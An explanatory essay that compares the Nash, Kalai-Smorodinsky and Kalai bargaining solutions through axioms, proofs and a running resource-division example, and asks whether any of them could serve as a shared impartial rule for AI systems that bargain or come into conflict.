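# The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and Kalai bargaining solutions, and whether any is the impartial choice for AI systems in conflict

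## What is a bargaining problem, and why would AI systems face one?

A bargaining problem arises when two or more parties could all gain from an agreement but want different ones. A buyer and a seller face one over a price, as do two states over a border. A bargaining solution is a rule that selects one agreement for any such problem. The three best known are the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains; the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained; and the Kalai solution, which gives the parties equal gains on a common scale. Economists have argued for decades over which of them, if any, is fair or natural. More recently, researchers who worry about conflict between AI systems have taken up the question, because two systems that apply different rules may fail to reach any agreement.

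### Agreements, disagreement and utility

The theory goes back to *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), in which the mathematician John Nash imagined two people, Bill and Jack, who can swap belongings but have no money. Each gives every item a number for how much he values it. If Bill trades his book, whip, ball and bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, Bill's total rises by 12 and Jack's by 5. If Jack keeps the knife, the increases are 6 and 7. Either swap leaves both men better off, but Bill prefers the first and Jack the second, and no other swap would be better for both men than either of these.

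A bargaining problem describes a dispute only by the payoffs each party could receive. The feasible set contains every combination of payoffs that some agreement would produce. The disagreement point records what each party receives if they reach no agreement, and a party's gain is its payoff from an agreement minus its payoff at that point. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no party can do better without another doing worse, and the efficient outcomes form the frontier of the feasible set. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that an agreement needs everyone's consent, while any one party can bring about disagreement alone. So nobody has to accept less than the disagreement payoff.

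*Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) defines a two-party bargaining problem as a compact, convex set S of payoff pairs and a point d in S, which gives the payoffs the parties get if they disagree. Compact means, roughly, that payoffs have limits and that S includes its edge. Convex means that the straight line between any two points of S stays inside S.

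The set of possible payoffs is convex because the parties can use lotteries. Suppose a couple can spend Sunday at the park or at the cinema. If they toss a coin to choose, each person's expected payoff is the average of their payoffs from the two outings. By varying the odds, they can reach every point on the line between the two pairs of payoffs. Lotteries matter most when the thing in dispute can't be divided. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, an early study of software negotiators, considers two agents whose goals cannot both be achieved. The agents can flip a coin to decide whose goal prevails, and bargain over how the coin is weighted.

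The averaging works only if payoffs are utilities, meaning numbers that represent a party's preferences over lotteries so that the utility of a lottery equals the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes. Nash took this idea from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Any party whose preferences over lotteries meet a few consistency conditions has such a utility function, but it is not unique. If u represents the preferences, so does au + b, for any positive a and any b, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature. Nash used this freedom to set both disagreement payoffs to zero, which still leaves each party's unit arbitrary. Bill's 12 and Jack's 5 therefore do not show that Bill gained more from the swap, since doubling all of Jack's numbers would turn his 5 into a 10 without changing his preferences.

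### The running example

Agents A and B have one unit of a resource to divide, say computing time. A gets a share x and B gets the rest, 1 − x. A's utility is simply x. B's utility is √(1 − x). If they fail to agree, both get 0. (Kıbrıs uses the same numbers for the European Union and a candidate country that negotiate over a tariff.)

| A's share x | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
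| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The frontier is the curve u_B = √(1 − u_A), with A's utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis. It runs from (0, 1) to (1, 0) and bulges outward. The points beneath it are also feasible, since the parties can always agree on a lottery that leaves some chance of disagreement.

The bulge reflects B's attitude to risk. A fair coin toss for the whole resource gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5. An even split also gives A 0.5, but it gives B 0.71, so B much prefers the split. B considers a guaranteed quarter of the resource exactly as good as the coin toss, while A would need a guaranteed half. Risk aversion here means only this kind of preference, and it doesn't require anything like nervousness. A system has B's utility function if its output grows with the square root of its computing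 time and it ranks gambles by expected output. B also loses more utility from each additional tenth of the resource it gives up, from about 0.05 for the first tenth to 0.32 for the last.

Every value of x from 0 to 1 is efficient, so A and B cannot choose one on efficiency alone. The theory considers only utilities, so an even split of the resource, which gives utilities of (0.5, 0.71), has no special standing.

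### What a rule is for

A bargaining solution, as Osborne (2018) defines it in his lecture slides, associates an outcome with every bargaining problem. A verdict on one case, such as giving A 0.6 and B 0.4, is hard to argue for or against, but a rule that covers every case can be checked for consistency. One can ask what happens to B if the resource grows, or whether the outcome changes if some agreements are removed or A's utility is restated in other units. Theorists write requirements for how the outcome should respond to such changes, called axioms, and look for the rules that meet them. The field is still active. *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* (Thomson, 2022) takes fifty pages to survey roughly ten years of new results.

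Nash meant his rule as a prediction. He assumed two highly rational people of equal bargaining skill, each fully informed about the other's preferences, and asked what each should expect to get. Used this way, the rule should be judged by how well it matches what bargainers do. An arbitrator could also use it as a recommendation, in which case it should be judged by whether the parties, or other people, would want a settlement to respect its axioms. An axiom can be convincing in one use and doubtful in the other. For example, efficiency is convincing in a recommendation because few people would want an arbitrator to waste gains, but it is doubtful in a prediction because real negotiators often walk away from good deals.

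Nash himself did not keep the two separate, since he also described the solution as a "fair bargain". *Fair Bargains* quotes the game theorist Ken Binmore's 1992 warning that it is a misunderstanding to read Nash's axioms as criteria for fair arbitration. It accepts this warning about the axioms but argues that Nash's theory still has a strong claim as an account of distributive justice.

For AI systems, a third use may matter more than either of these. Two parties who would both rather agree than fight need to expect the same agreement, and a rule they both know can supply it. For this purpose, sharing a rule matters more than having the best one. A and B get a deal if they both apply the same mediocre rule, but they may get nothing if they apply different rules, even excellent ones.

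### AI systems as bargainers

AI agents already bargain for people. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studies language-model agents in procurement, where their offers and concessions directly determine the contract terms. Firms can send such agents to suppliers they could not otherwise afford to negotiate with individually, so a systematic error recurs across many contracts. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of personal agents that bargain for their users, cites two 2026 projects by the AI company Anthropic, one of them a marketplace run by its Claude models.

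A bad procurement contract is survivable, but AI safety researchers are concerned about later systems bargaining over higher stakes. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni (2026) suggests that advanced AIs might bargain over the allocation of computing power, legal settlements, or the specification that a jointly trained successor should follow. His examples also include diplomacy between national AI projects and norms for settling space.

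Such systems would have different goals because they would work for different people. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, describe two companies that train negotiating systems separately and deploy them without consulting each other. Even if each system serves its own company faithfully, the companies still want different contracts. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, makes the same point with the Cuban Missile Crisis. Both governments would have regarded total nuclear war as a catastrophe, yet they came close to one. Alignment, in the usual sense of getting a system to do what its developers want, does not solve this problem.

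Conflict can also arise from commitments, which are binding and credible restrictions on one's own later choices. Software may be better at making them than people are, because one program might be able to verify what another will do. DiGiovanni gives the example of an agent that demands everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half and fights if the two disagree. Torges argues that a party committed to refusing unfair offers is harder to exploit, which is why a system might refuse a poor offer even when it knows that war will follow. A system might acquire such a commitment in training, by imitating people, or because its developers put it there. But if one side has bound itself to demand 50 per cent and the other to demand 70, neither can lower its demand to reach a deal.

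What the systems lose by failing to agree depends on the disagreement point. In the running example, they lose only the resource. Between heavily armed systems, disagreement could mean a war that leaves both far worse off than before, and Torges counts human extinction among the worst cases. He also considers whether the two sides could fight a little and then resume negotiating. Perhaps they could, but highly destructive weapons or irrevocable commitments might make that impossible.

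The bargaining problem is an idealisation of AI conflict, and it is hard to say how accurate it is. Nash considered only the case in which neither party can affect the other without its consent, so the situation fixed the disagreement point. In a conflict, the disagreement point depends on what the parties decide to do to each other. The classical theory also requires parties with well-behaved utility functions, while DiGiovanni deliberately does not assume that advanced AIs would maximise expected utility.

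### Finding a deal and choosing one

Some negotiations fail because the parties never find a good deal. They hide what they want, or one side mistakes a real threat for a bluff. More information would often help. In other negotiations, the parties know what the good deals are but cannot agree on which one to take.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give a small case of the second kind. Two AI assistants must agree on a time for their principals to meet. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and a third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Each assistant is a program that can read the other's code. Suppose each side thinks the other has probably sent a program that asks for its own favourite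 slot but gives way to an opponent that always insists on its own. The best reply to that program is one that always insists, so both sides send one and the principals don't meet. Both sides knew all the payoffs in advance, so a better search for deals would not have helped.

Torges calls this a mixed-motive coordination problem, in which the parties share an interest in agreeing but want different agreements. He argues that greater intelligence alone would not remove it. Stastny and colleagues write that research on cooperation between learning systems has mostly used games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which only one outcome looks like cooperation. Systems that do well in those games have never had to choose between two cooperative outcomes that favour different players.

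### Symmetry

One way to resolve this would be for both sides to be impartial. Suppose two friends want to go to a concert together. Bach is worth 3 to the first and 2 to the second, Stravinsky is worth 2 and 3, and going separately is worth nothing to either. If they flip a fair coin to choose the concert, each gets 2.5 on average, and neither has more reason to complain than the other.

The symmetry axiom formalizes this thought. A two-party problem is symmetric if the disagreement payoffs are equal and (b, a) is feasible whenever the payoff pair (a, b) is. A rule satisfies symmetry if it gives both parties the same payoff in every symmetric problem. Nash interpreted the axiom as an assumption that the parties have equal bargaining skill, which suits a theory meant to predict how they will bargain. If the theory is instead meant to recommend an outcome, the axiom means that an arbitrator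 should not treat the parties differently when nothing in the problem distinguishes them.

Symmetry excludes the dictatorial rule that Kıbrıs describes, which gives one party as much as possible and leaves the others at their disagreement payoffs. In the running example, this rule would give A the whole resource. It meets most of the other standard requirements. The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and Kalai solutions all satisfy symmetry, and in a symmetric problem all three select the same point, the best one at which payoffs are equal.

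The running example is not symmetric, though. The pair (0.75, 0.5) is feasible, but its mirror image (0.5, 0.75) is not, because B can get at most 0.71 when A gets 0.5. Rescaling the payoffs can't make the problem symmetric, since each party's best payoff is already 1 and changing one party's scale relative to the other's would make these unequal. A slightly stronger axiom, anonymity, also covers asymmetric problems. It requires that if A and B trade places in every respect, their payoffs trade places too. This links the solution of a problem to the solution of its mirror image but doesn't determine either one.

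Symmetry also depends only on utilities. *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries* (de Clippel, 2009) shows how far this can differ from the ordinary meaning of the word. Two risk-neutral parties with $4 to share face a symmetric problem, and $2 each is the natural answer. Now suppose the first party can make a profit of up to $16 and the second up to $4. If the first party's utility is measured in units of four dollars, the problem is identical in utilities, so symmetry requires an average of $8 for the first party and $2 for the second. People would disagree about whether that is impartial.

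Stastny and colleagues define impartiality in much the same way, requiring that a measure of overall welfare not change when the players swap places. They then alter the concert game so that Bach is worth 4 to one friend and 1 to the other, while Stravinsky is worth 2 to each. Bach gives the larger total, 5 against 4. Stravinsky gives the worse-off friend more, 2 against 1. Tossing a fair coin to choose the concert gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the largest product. The sum, the minimum and the product all stay the same when the friends swap places, so each of the three answers is impartial in this sense. Two AI systems could therefore both be built to be impartial, pick different answers, and end up at the disagreement point. The remaining questions are whether a stronger idea of impartiality would single out one rule, and whether separately built systems would have any reason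 to expect each other to follow it.

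## How do the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions differ?

The two rules each follow from four axioms, three of which they share: efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance. Scale invariance means that changing the zero or the unit of a party's utility doesn't change the agreement. Kapeller and Steinerberger's *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) compares this to weighing a cake in kilograms or pounds, which should make no difference to who gets which piece. Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* calls a rule "standard" if it meets all three axioms.

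These axioms alone determine the solution to some problems. Suppose the frontier is a straight line from A's best outcome, where B gains nothing, to B's best outcome, where A gains nothing. Measuring each party's gain as a fraction of its largest possible gain makes the problem symmetric. Every standard rule then picks the midpoint, where each party gets half of its largest possible gain. In a common case that Nash mentioned, two parties who can pay each other in money, and whose utility rises in proportion to money, should make the same profit. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions can therefore differ only when the frontier bends, as it does in the running example.

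### Nash: the largest product

Nash's fourth axiom is independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose a rule picks an agreement from a feasible set. If some of the other agreements then become impossible and the disagreement point doesn't change, the rule must still pick the same agreement.

Nash proved that the only rule satisfying all four axioms is the one that maximises the product of the gains, (u_A − d_A)(u_B − d_B). In his barter example, this rule selects the swap that gains Bill 12 and Jack 5, for a product of 60. If Jack keeps the knife, the product is 42.

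A product of utilities doesn't measure anything in particular, but the choice of units doesn't affect which option has the largest product. Multiplying all of Jack's numbers by four changes the two products to 240 and 168, so the first swap still has the larger product. The sums change from 17 and 13 to 32 and 34, so a rule that maximised the sum would switch to the other swap merely because Jack had changed his units.

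The product rule satisfies the axioms. The agreement with the largest product remains the maximum when other agreements are removed. Only one agreement can maximize the product, because if two tied, the point halfway between them would have a larger product. In a symmetric problem, that agreement must therefore lie on the diagonal, where payoffs are equal.

The harder part is to show that no other rule will do. Take any rule that satisfies the axioms. Set both disagreement payoffs to zero and choose the units so that the point with the largest product becomes (1, 1), which scale invariance permits. In these units, every feasible pair (a, b) has a + b ≤ 2. To see why, suppose some pair had a larger sum. By convexity, the parties could move a small fraction t of the way from (1, 1) towards that pair, and the product there would be

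1 + t(a + b − 2) + t²(a − 1)(b − 1).

When t is small enough, the last term is too small to matter and the product exceeds 1. But 1 was the largest product available, so no such pair exists.

The gains in the feasible set therefore fit inside the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). (Nash used a large square with one side along the line a + b = 2, since his sets could include payoffs worse than disagreement.) The triangle is symmetric, so by symmetry and efficiency the rule must pick (1, 1) there. The real feasible set is a part of the triangle that contains (1, 1), so by independence the rule must pick (1, 1) from it too. Restoring the original units turns (1, 1) back into the agreement with the largest product of gains.

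In the running example, the product is x√(1 − x), which peaks at x = 2/3. A gets 0.667 of the resource and B gets 0.333, for utilities of 0.667 and 0.577. The rescaling in the proof multiplies A's utility by 1.5 and B's by 1.732. The even split then becomes (0.75, 1.22), which sums to slightly less than 2.

The triangle contains agreements that A and B could never make. At its corner (2, 0), for example, A would have a third more than the whole resource. So the proof derives the answer to the real problem from an imaginary one with better options, and the independence axiom justifies this step. Critics of the Nash solution have mostly attacked this axiom.

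### Kalai-Smorodinsky: equal fractions

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, kept the three shared axioms and replaced independence with individual monotonicity. Suppose the feasible set changes so that A's best payoff stays the same and, for every payoff A might receive, the most B can receive is at least as high as before. Individual monotonicity requires that B not end up with less. The same holds with A and B exchanged.

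Again, only one rule satisfies these conditions. It uses the ideal point, which combines the best payoff each party could get without pushing the other below its disagreement payoff. Both parties can almost never get these payoffs together, so the ideal point usually lies outside the feasible set. The rule selects the point where a straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point meets the frontier. Every point on that line gives both parties the same fraction of their largest possible gain.

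The Kalai-Smorodinsky proof puts a symmetric set inside the feasible set, whereas Nash's proof puts one around it. Choose units so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the ideal point is (1, 1), and let (c, c) be the point where the diagonal meets the frontier. Assume that parties can always throw payoffs away, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are feasible. Their midpoint is then feasible too, so c is at least one half. The four-sided figure with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (c, c) and (0, 1) is symmetric, so any rule that satisfies the axioms must pick (c, c) from it.

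This figure lies inside the feasible set and has the same ideal point. For each payoff to A, the most B can get is at least as high in the full set as in the figure, and A's best payoff is 1 in both. By individual monotonicity, B therefore gets at least c in the full set, and by the same argument so does A. Since (c, c) is efficient, no other feasible point gives both at least c, so the rule must pick (c, c).

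In the running example, both best payoffs are 1, so equal fractions mean equal utilities. Solving x = √(1 − x) gives x = 0.618.

| | A's share | A's utility | B's utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.354 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.577 | 0.385 |

Both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions can be derived without assuming efficiency. According to *Efficiency-free characterizations of the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution* (2014), Roth did this for the Nash solution in 1977 by requiring instead that both parties gain something. Two years later he weakened this to a requirement that neither party loses, which allowed only one other rule, under which the parties always stay at the disagreement point. The paper derives analogous results for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

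Nash's theorem is more robust than the Kalai-Smorodinsky theorem when the axioms refer to goods instead of utilities. de Clippel restated Nash's axioms for physical agreements and lotteries over them, and recovered the Nash solution by adding one condition, that preferences over impossible agreements don't affect the outcome. He found that a similar result holds for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution if and only if the parties may bargain over several goods, so a theory that covered only the division of a single resource, like the one A and B share, would not be enough to pick it out.

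### Why the more cautious party gets less

Both rules give B less than half of the resource, and B's aversion to risk is the reason.

The Nash solution maximises the product of the two utilities. Moving one hundredth of the resource from B to A, starting from an even split, raises A's utility by 2 per cent, from 0.5 to 0.51, and lowers B's by only about 1 per cent, so the product rises. Further transfers keep raising it until A has two-thirds of the resource, where one more hundredth would add 1.5 per cent to A's utility and take 1.5 per cent from B's. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A and B equal fractions of their best payoffs. At an even split A has 50 per cent of its best payoff and B has 71 per cent, so this solution also requires a transfer to A.

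These percentages correspond to how much risk each side would accept. Suppose each has been offered 0.5 and can hold out for 0.6 at some risk of getting nothing. A would accept up to a 17 per cent chance of disagreement, and B only up to about 9 per cent.

The effect grows as B becomes more risk-averse. Let B's utility be its share of the resource raised to the power r. B is risk-neutral when r = 1 and more risk-averse as r gets smaller. The running example uses r = 0.5.

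| r | A's share under Nash | A's share under Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.618 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.724 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.835 |

This is plausible as a prediction, since a party that can't risk a breakdown will often concede. It is much less comfortable as a recommendation, since an arbitrator would be giving B less because B has more to fear from ending up with nothing. Not every rule has this effect. *Monotonicity with Respect to the Disagreement Point and Risk Sensitivity* (Lahiri, 1988) proposes a solution under which, with two parties, becoming more risk-averse helps a party and hurts its opponent.

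Many people would also want an arbitrator to distinguish between a system whose output levels off and one whose designers made it cautious about gambles. But both systems can have B's utility function, in which case the axioms require the same outcome for both.

### What each rule gives up

Kalai and Smorodinsky argued against the Nash solution using two bargaining problems. In both, disagreement gives each party 0. The first problem's frontier runs through (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and (1, 0). It is symmetric, so both solutions select (0.75, 0.75). The second problem's frontier runs from (0, 1) to (1, 0.7) and then straight down to (1, 0). Every agreement from the first problem is still possible, and for any payoff to the first party, the most the second can get is at least as high as before. For instance, when the first party gets its maximum of 1, the second can now get 0.7 instead of 0.

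The Nash solution moves to (1, 0.7). The first party gets all the benefit, and the second drops from 0.75 to 0.7 even though its options improved. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party about 0.769, slightly more than before. Kapeller and Steinerberger draw another example in which the feasible set grows and the Nash solution moves from (0.7, 0.7) to (0.8, 0.65), while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution doesn't change.

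The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can also be awkward, because a party can get less after losing options it would never have received. Let the feasible payoffs be all pairs that sum to at most 1, with disagreement at (0, 0). Both solutions pick (0.5, 0.5). Now suppose a regulation caps the second party's payoff at 0.5. The Nash solution doesn't change. But the second party's best possible payoff has fallen from 1 to 0.5, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to (0.667, 0.333), which cuts the second party's payoff by a third.

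No standard rule can avoid both problems, as the capped triangle shows. Independence requires (0.5, 0.5). Rescaling the second party's payoffs by a factor of two makes each party's best payoff 1 and turns that point into (0.5, 1). The rescaled set contains the symmetric figure with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (2/3, 2/3) and (0, 1), from which a standard rule picks (2/3, 2/3). Individual monotonicity therefore requires that the first party get at least two-thirds in the rescaled set, but independence requires that it get a half.

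### Should options that nobody takes affect the outcome?

Nash defended independence by arguing that if two rational people would agree on a certain bargain with every option open, they should also be willing to promise each other not to pursue some of the bargains they would have rejected. The promise leaves them with fewer options but gives them no reason to change their choice.

Incentives are also an argument for the Nash solution. If rejected options affect the result, parties have a reason to fight over them. In the capped triangle, the second party would raise its Kalai-Smorodinsky payoff from 0.333 to 0.5 by showing that the cap doesn't apply, even though neither side expects it to get more than half. Bargainers could put a lot of effort into proving what they could have gotten in cases that will never arise. The Nash solution avoids this. It is also easier to check, because on a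 convex set, if no small change to an agreement would raise the product, no large change would either.

Critics reply that an option can matter without being chosen. Kapeller and Steinerberger trace this objection to the 1957 book by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. In the capped triangle, (0.5, 0.5) gives the second party its maximum but the first party only half of its own. The first party could reasonably ask why it should make all the concessions. Nash's promise doesn't resolve this objection, because people who promise to drop some options have already used the larger set to decide what is fair, while two parties who have only ever known the capped set have not.

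Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, bases the objection on the balance of bargaining power, which may shift when a set shrinks. Full independence stops a rule from responding to that shift. He notes that the objection fails if an arbitrator already has a fixed measure of social welfare. Independence then follows automatically, since removing inferior options doesn't change which of the others scores highest. But scale invariance becomes doubtful, because a fixed measure would compare payoffs on the scales they come in. This is a difficulty for the Nash solution as a standard of fairness, because its defender has to say both that the parties' payoffs have no common scale and that the pair should choose as if one fixed standard ranked their options.

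There is also an incentive argument for individual monotonicity. Under the Nash solution, the second party in the 1975 example loses 0.05 when the new agreements become available. If those agreements depended on some technology, that party would do better to prevent anyone from building it. The Nash solution can therefore reward a party for destroying options, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can reward a party for inventing them. Which problem is worse presumably depends on whether options are easier to destroy or to invent.

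The Nash solution's treatment of the second party is less arbitrary than it looks. Moving from (1, 0.7) to the Kalai-Smorodinsky point would cut the first party's payoff by 23 per cent and raise the second party's by 10 per cent. These percentages don't depend on the units used. Someone who thinks a large proportional loss should outweigh a small proportional gain has a reason to stay at (1, 0.7).

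Individual monotonicity is also weaker than it sounds, because it applies only while the other party's best payoff stays fixed. Lifting the cap in the triangle example lowers the first party's Kalai-Smorodinsky payoff from 0.667 to 0.5, even though every earlier agreement is still available. Ruling out such losses requires strong monotonicity, which leads to the Kalai solution.

Treutlein (2023) objects to the ideal point itself. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, which studies how agents who can't communicate might still compromise, he rejects the idea that a party deserves more because its best case is better. He thinks a fair deal between two parties splits the gains equally or according to their power, and that an equal split makes sense only if they have some common currency. The objection has some force, since in one party's best case the other typically gains nothing,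 and it is unclear why that should set the standard for a fair deal.

Kapeller and Steinerberger support the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution on different grounds. They imagine a couple who agree to divide their property by some rule, except for a vase that both insist is theirs. A court awards the vase at random, favouring neither side. This shifts the disagreement point slightly, and the couple then apply the rule to what is left. A party that gains on average from such rulings has an incentive to keep disputing more items.

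In their example, the first party can get at most 1, the second can get at most 1 minus half of the first's payoff, and disagreement gives (0.2, 0.1). The Nash solution is (1, 0.5). If each court ruling moves the disagreement point by a small distance ε in a random direction, the second party gains about 0.17ε on average and the first loses about 0.35ε. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, (0.733, 0.633), the second party gains only 0.057ε² on average, which is far smaller when ε is small. Neither solution completely removes the incentive to go to court. Kapeller and Steinerberger derive a benchmark allocation from which neither party would want to do so, and argue that a reasonable rule should never do worse than this benchmark. They write that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution seems always to pass this test; the Nash solution does not. This favours the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, but the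 argument assumes that courts are free, random and always open.

### More than two parties

The Nash solution extends to any number of parties without modification. It is still the outcome with the largest product of gains, and the proof carries over.

With more than two parties, the Nash solution can also be justified without the independence axiom. Suppose several parties reach an agreement, and some of them take their payoffs and leave. If the rest reopen the talks over what they can still achieve, given what the others took, Terje Lensberg's stability axiom requires that they end up with the same payoffs as before. As Treutlein sets out, Lensberg proved in 1988 that only the Nash solution satisfies stability, efficiency, scale invariance and anonymity. The Nash solution is stable because, once C's gain is fixed, the agreement that maximises the product of all three gains also maximises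 the product of A's and B's.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can fail this test. Suppose A, B and C divide one unit of computing time, each values it in proportion to the amount, and B can use at most half. Their best possible payoffs are 1, 0.5 and 1, so giving each the same fraction of its best payoff yields 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Suppose C then takes its 0.4 and leaves. Of the remaining 0.6, A could use all and B could use 0.5. If A and B apply the rule again, A gets 0.327 and B gets 0.273, so B would gain by reopening the deal. The Nash solution gives each of the three a third, and if C left with its share, A and B would still get a third each.

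Roth showed in 1979 that the Kalai-Smorodinsky axioms contradict each other when there are three parties. Suppose A, B and C can fund one of two projects, or hold a lottery between them. The first gives them payoffs of (1, 0, 1) and the second gives them (0, 1, 1), so every efficient agreement gives C a payoff of 1. Then a third project becomes available, with payoffs of (1, 1, 0). The problem is now symmetric, so efficiency and symmetry require two-thirds for each party, which they can get from an even lottery among the three projects. C's payoff has dropped from 1 to 0.667, although every earlier agreement is still possible and each party's best payoff is still 1. This violates individual monotonicity, so no rule for three parties can satisfy that axiom together with efficiency and symmetry.

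One fix is to weaken efficiency so that it rules out an agreement only if another would be better for everyone. We can then keep the equal-fractions rule, but with the first two projects it gives each party 0.5, even though C could get another 0.5 without reducing anyone else's payoff. A second fix is to raise the lowest fraction as far as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. C then gets its full payoff of 1 from the first two projects but gets less when the third is added. Nakamura points out that this version also violates continuity, so a tiny change in the problem can produce a large change in the outcome.

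Treutlein describes a more recent set of axioms, due to Karos, Muto and Rachmilevitch in 2018. They keep individual monotonicity, guarantee each of n parties at least 1/n of its best payoff, and include a limited form of independence that applies only when everyone's best payoff shrinks by the same proportion. He finds these axioms more contrived than those for the Nash solution, and they do look assembled for the purpose compared with Lensberg's single idea about parties who leave.

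Treutlein adds an example in which two of three parties have exactly the same goal, and one unit of surplus must be divided between that goal and the third party's. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each goal half. The Nash solution gives the shared goal two-thirds, because its gain counts twice in the product. Treutlein thinks this is right, since two parties hold that goal. But a rule that favours numbers also rewards a party for splitting into several, which would be easy for software that can copy itself. Whether the Nash answer is an advantage therefore depends on whether the extra parties already existed or were created by splitting.

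### One family of rules

Recent work has looked for what the two rules have in common by requiring independence only where the usual objection to it doesn't apply. *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity* (2011) had already derived that solution from a restricted form of independence and an axiom about changes in the disagreement point, without individual monotonicity. Nakamura's version requires independence only when all parties have equal best payoffs, both before and after options are removed. The capped triangle doesn't meet this condition, since the cap lowers only one party's best payoff.

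His theorem describes every rule that satisfies this weak independence along with efficiency, scale invariance, anonymity and continuity. It also covers problems in which the parties can't use lotteries, where a rule may select several outcomes. The simpler rules in the family score an agreement by a weighted product, f_A^w × f_B^(1 − w), where f_A and f_B are the fractions of their best payoffs that parties A and B receive, and the weight w is between 0 and 1. Each of these rules allows a certain range of weights, scores each agreement by whichever allowed weight gives the lowest result, and picks the agreement with the highest score.

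If the only allowed weight is one half, this is the Nash solution. If every weight is allowed, the lowest score comes from putting all the weight on the party with the smaller fraction, so the best agreement makes that fraction as large as possible. This is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. In the running example, A gets 0.649 of the resource if weights from 0.48 to 0.52 are allowed, and 0.621 if weights from 0.45 to 0.55 are. Any range wider than about 0.447 to 0.553 gives A the Kalai-Smorodinsky share of 0.618.

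The general formula adds a second step. Nakamura describes an optimistic planner who consults several experts, each of whom dislikes inequality. An expert c attaches a number c(w) to each set of weights w, with smaller numbers for weights it finds more reasonable, and reports the lowest value of c(w) times the weighted product. The planner then takes the highest of the reports:

max over c, min over w, of c(w) × ∏ (x_i / b_i)^(w_i),

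where x_i is party i's payoff, b_i is its best payoff, and disagreement gives everyone 0.

The family is very large. It includes the rule that maximises the sum of the fractions, which gives A 0.75 of the resource, more than either the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does. These three rules also belong to a simpler family, which Rachmilevitch attributes to Joel Sobel. Each rule in that family maximises (½f_A^a + ½f_B^a)^(1/a) for some number a no greater than 1. The sum rule has a = 1, the Nash solution is the limit as a approaches 0, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the limit as a falls towards minus infinity.

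Rachmilevitch gets a narrower range by requiring somewhat more independence. When a rule agrees with the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution on a problem, and some options other than the chosen agreement are then removed, he requires the rule's new choice to lie between the old agreement and the new Kalai-Smorodinsky point. Any standard rule that meets this requirement and ignores options worse than disagreement gives each party at least the smaller of its Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky payoffs. In the running example, A's share must therefore lie between 0.618 and 0.667. Rachmilevitch concedes that there are other ways to define a compromise between the two axioms.

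## Can the gains of different parties be compared, as Kalai's solution requires?

Under both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, a party can end up with less because new agreements have become possible. In 1977 Ehud Kalai described a family of rules that avoid this by giving up scale invariance. His rules depend on how the size of one party's gain compares with the other's, so they can't be applied until someone has decided how much of A's utility counts as much as one unit of B's.

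### Gains in a fixed proportion

To apply one of Kalai's proportional solutions, choose a positive weight for each party. Then start at the disagreement point and raise both payoffs in the ratio of the weights until they can go no further. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions*, writes the result as

d + εp,

where d is the disagreement point, p is the list of weights, and ε is the largest number that keeps the result feasible. In the running example, weights of 2 and 1 mean that A must gain twice as much as B. Solving x = 2√(1 − x) gives A 0.828 of the resource.

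If the rule must also satisfy symmetry, the weights must be equal, because unequal weights would give the parties different payoffs even in a symmetric problem. This leaves the equal-gains rule, which is what people usually mean by the Kalai solution. In the running example it gives A 0.618, the same as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, but only because each party's best payoff is 1.

### More options never hurt

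Strong monotonicity requires that no party lose when the feasible set grows, even if the growth changes the parties' best payoffs. In a two-party version of Kalai's theorem, Kıbrıs proves that only the equal-gains rule satisfies all four of strong monotonicity, symmetry, weak efficiency and translation invariance. Weak efficiency rules out an agreement only if another would make both parties better off. Translation invariance means that a party may freely choose the zero of its utility function, but not the unit.

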